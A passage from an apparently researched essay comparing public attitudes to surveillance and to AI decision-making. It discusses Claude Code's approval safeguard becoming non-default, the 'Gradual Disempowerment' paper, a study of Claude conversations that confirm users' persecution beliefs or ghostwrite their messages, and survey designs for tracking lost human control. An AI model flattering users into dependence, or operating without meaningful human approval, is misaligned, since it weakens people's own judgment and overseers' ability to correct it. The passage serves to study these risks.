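Legislatures can also change the rule. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organizations automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards such as human review. Public concern about AI in welfare had just risen in Britain, so the change did not follow a drop in people's expectations.

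Anthropic's change to Claude Code is the clearest case of a company changing a limit to match how people behave. Users stopped using a safeguard attentively, and the company cited their inattention in explaining why the safeguard should no longer be the default. Anthropic may well be right that it had stopped protecting anyone. But the same reasoning would justify dropping any form of human approval once people perform it carelessly, and people tend to become careless when they check a reliable machine.

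### Seeing what has been lost

People can notice a bad decision more easily than they can notice a camera. Someone whose benefit claim fails knows the same day, and a programmer whose software crashes can find the faulty line. Bad decisions therefore lead to complaints and corrections that secret data collection does not, so errors in AI systems should be easier to catch than abuses of surveillance.

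This works only if people know that a machine was involved and can find out why it made its decision. In 2024, 54 percent of people in Britain were concerned about a lack of transparency in AI that assesses benefit claims, and 60 percent worried that officials would rely on it too much. According to DSIT, 53 percent thought public services used AI at least sometimes, and 23 percent did not know. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may blame a careless official, and a customer who is refused a loan has no way to learn whether a person would have approved it.

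Correcting errors also does not restore people's influence over decisions. A welfare office might replace its caseworkers with a system that makes fewer mistakes. Each claimant would be better off, and nobody would have a bad decision to report. If a new minister years later ordered the office to turn away people who were plainly entitled to help, the system would carry out the order overnight, whereas caseworkers might have objected, delayed or leaked it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss when they write that AI systems might work as requested in each place while society as a whole drifts away from what people want.

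"Gradual Disempowerment" describes the decline of human influence as hard to measure because researchers lack outside reference points. It proposes indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that AI produces, and the complexity of legislation. Economic growth would be a misleading indicator, since people could grow richer as their influence declined.

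*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can approve of AI conversations that could weaken their own judgment. The study analyzed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. It looked for cases such as Claude confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, passing definitive moral judgment on somebody the user knows, or writing entire personal messages that the user then appears to send word for word. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

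Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the sample), though the rate was much higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time, perhaps because people were relying on Claude more heavily or because more of them were discussing personal matters with it. Users rated conversations with this potential higher than others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what people like in the short term may conflict with what keeps them in charge of their lives.

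Approval is less reassuring for AI decisions than for cameras. People who approve of cameras have weighed the practice and accepted it, but the conversation in which a user approves of an AI's decision may also be affecting their judgment. The study measured the potential for harm, not actual harm, and many people who let Claude write a difficult message will have had good reasons to be glad of the help.

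### The cost of going back

Surveillance has proved easier to reverse than many critics expected, except where data has already spread. A town that cancels its license plate readers loses an investigative tool, but it does not go bankrupt, even if a neighboring town keeps its own.

Individuals can easily stop using a chatbot, as the 42 percent of British adults who limit their use suggest, but an institution may find it much harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will replace them, perhaps years before it does. A law firm that hires no trainees for ten years cannot return to human research by canceling a software subscription, because the experienced lawyers it would need do not exist. Competition makes going back even harder for any firm or country that does so alone, so Kulveit and colleagues think limits will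 need international coordination.

This premise is therefore stronger for AI than for surveillance, at least for institutions, but it is mostly a forecast. The British public seems to share part of the worry, since 66 percent thought that chatbots could reduce problem-solving and critical thinking skills.

### Lessons for tracking the influence of AI

To find out in 2040 whether people gave up control over decisions to AI, researchers will need measurements from the 2020s. The record on privacy suggests how to make them.

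The question wording, the question order and the way analysts group the answers have to stay the same from year to year. The sudden optimism in the British tracker shows the risk of changing them. If a change is unavoidable, pollsters can split the sample that year and ask half of it the old question.

A tracker also needs a dated reference point. Kulveit and colleagues are right that nobody can say how much influence people ought to have over an economy, just as nobody can calculate the right amount of privacy, but researchers can still record what happened in a given year. The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey of November 2022 is valuable because it recorded British opinion just before ChatGPT's release. Governments could do the same for their own decisions by publishing how many benefit claims a machine decided without human review each year, how many claimants appealed, and how many won.

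The most useful improvement would be to separate questions that existing surveys run together. Suppose that 60 percent of people live with AI decisions without complaint in two countries. In one, they approve and could ask for a human official at any time. In the other, they object but would wait a year for an appointment. A survey about use or general concern might not distinguish the two. For AI that decides benefit claims, a tracker could repeat these four questions:

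| What it measures | Question | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Do you think AI decides claims like yours? | 53% think public services use AI at least sometimes (DSIT, 2024) |
| Approval | Should it be allowed to? | 63% are uncomfortable with AI decisions that affect them (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) |
| Resignation | If you objected, would it make any difference? | 57% of Americans feel little or no control over AI in their lives (Pew Research Center, 2025) |
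| Ability to refuse | Could a person decide your claim instead, at no cost to you? | 42% deliberately limit their own use of AI (King's College London, 2026) |

The existing results are imperfect substitutes for asking about refusal. The 42 percent, for example, were limiting tools they could avoid, so that result is not evidence about claimants who cannot avoid the benefits system. Kate Devlin of King's College London argues that people need meaningful ways to choose when AI applies to them and to opt out where it matters. Without a question on refusal, we would not know whether people have these options.

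Reports on how often people delegate to AI should also state the default settings. In the gift card experiment, most people kept whichever card they started with. Similarly, now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code, the share of users who let it run without approving each step will rise even if nobody trusts it more.

Finally, trackers should record who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, according to Pew Research Center, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. The presidency changed hands in between, and the parties' positions reversed, as they had over wiretapping. Because the two shifts partly offset each other, the national figure rose by only five points.
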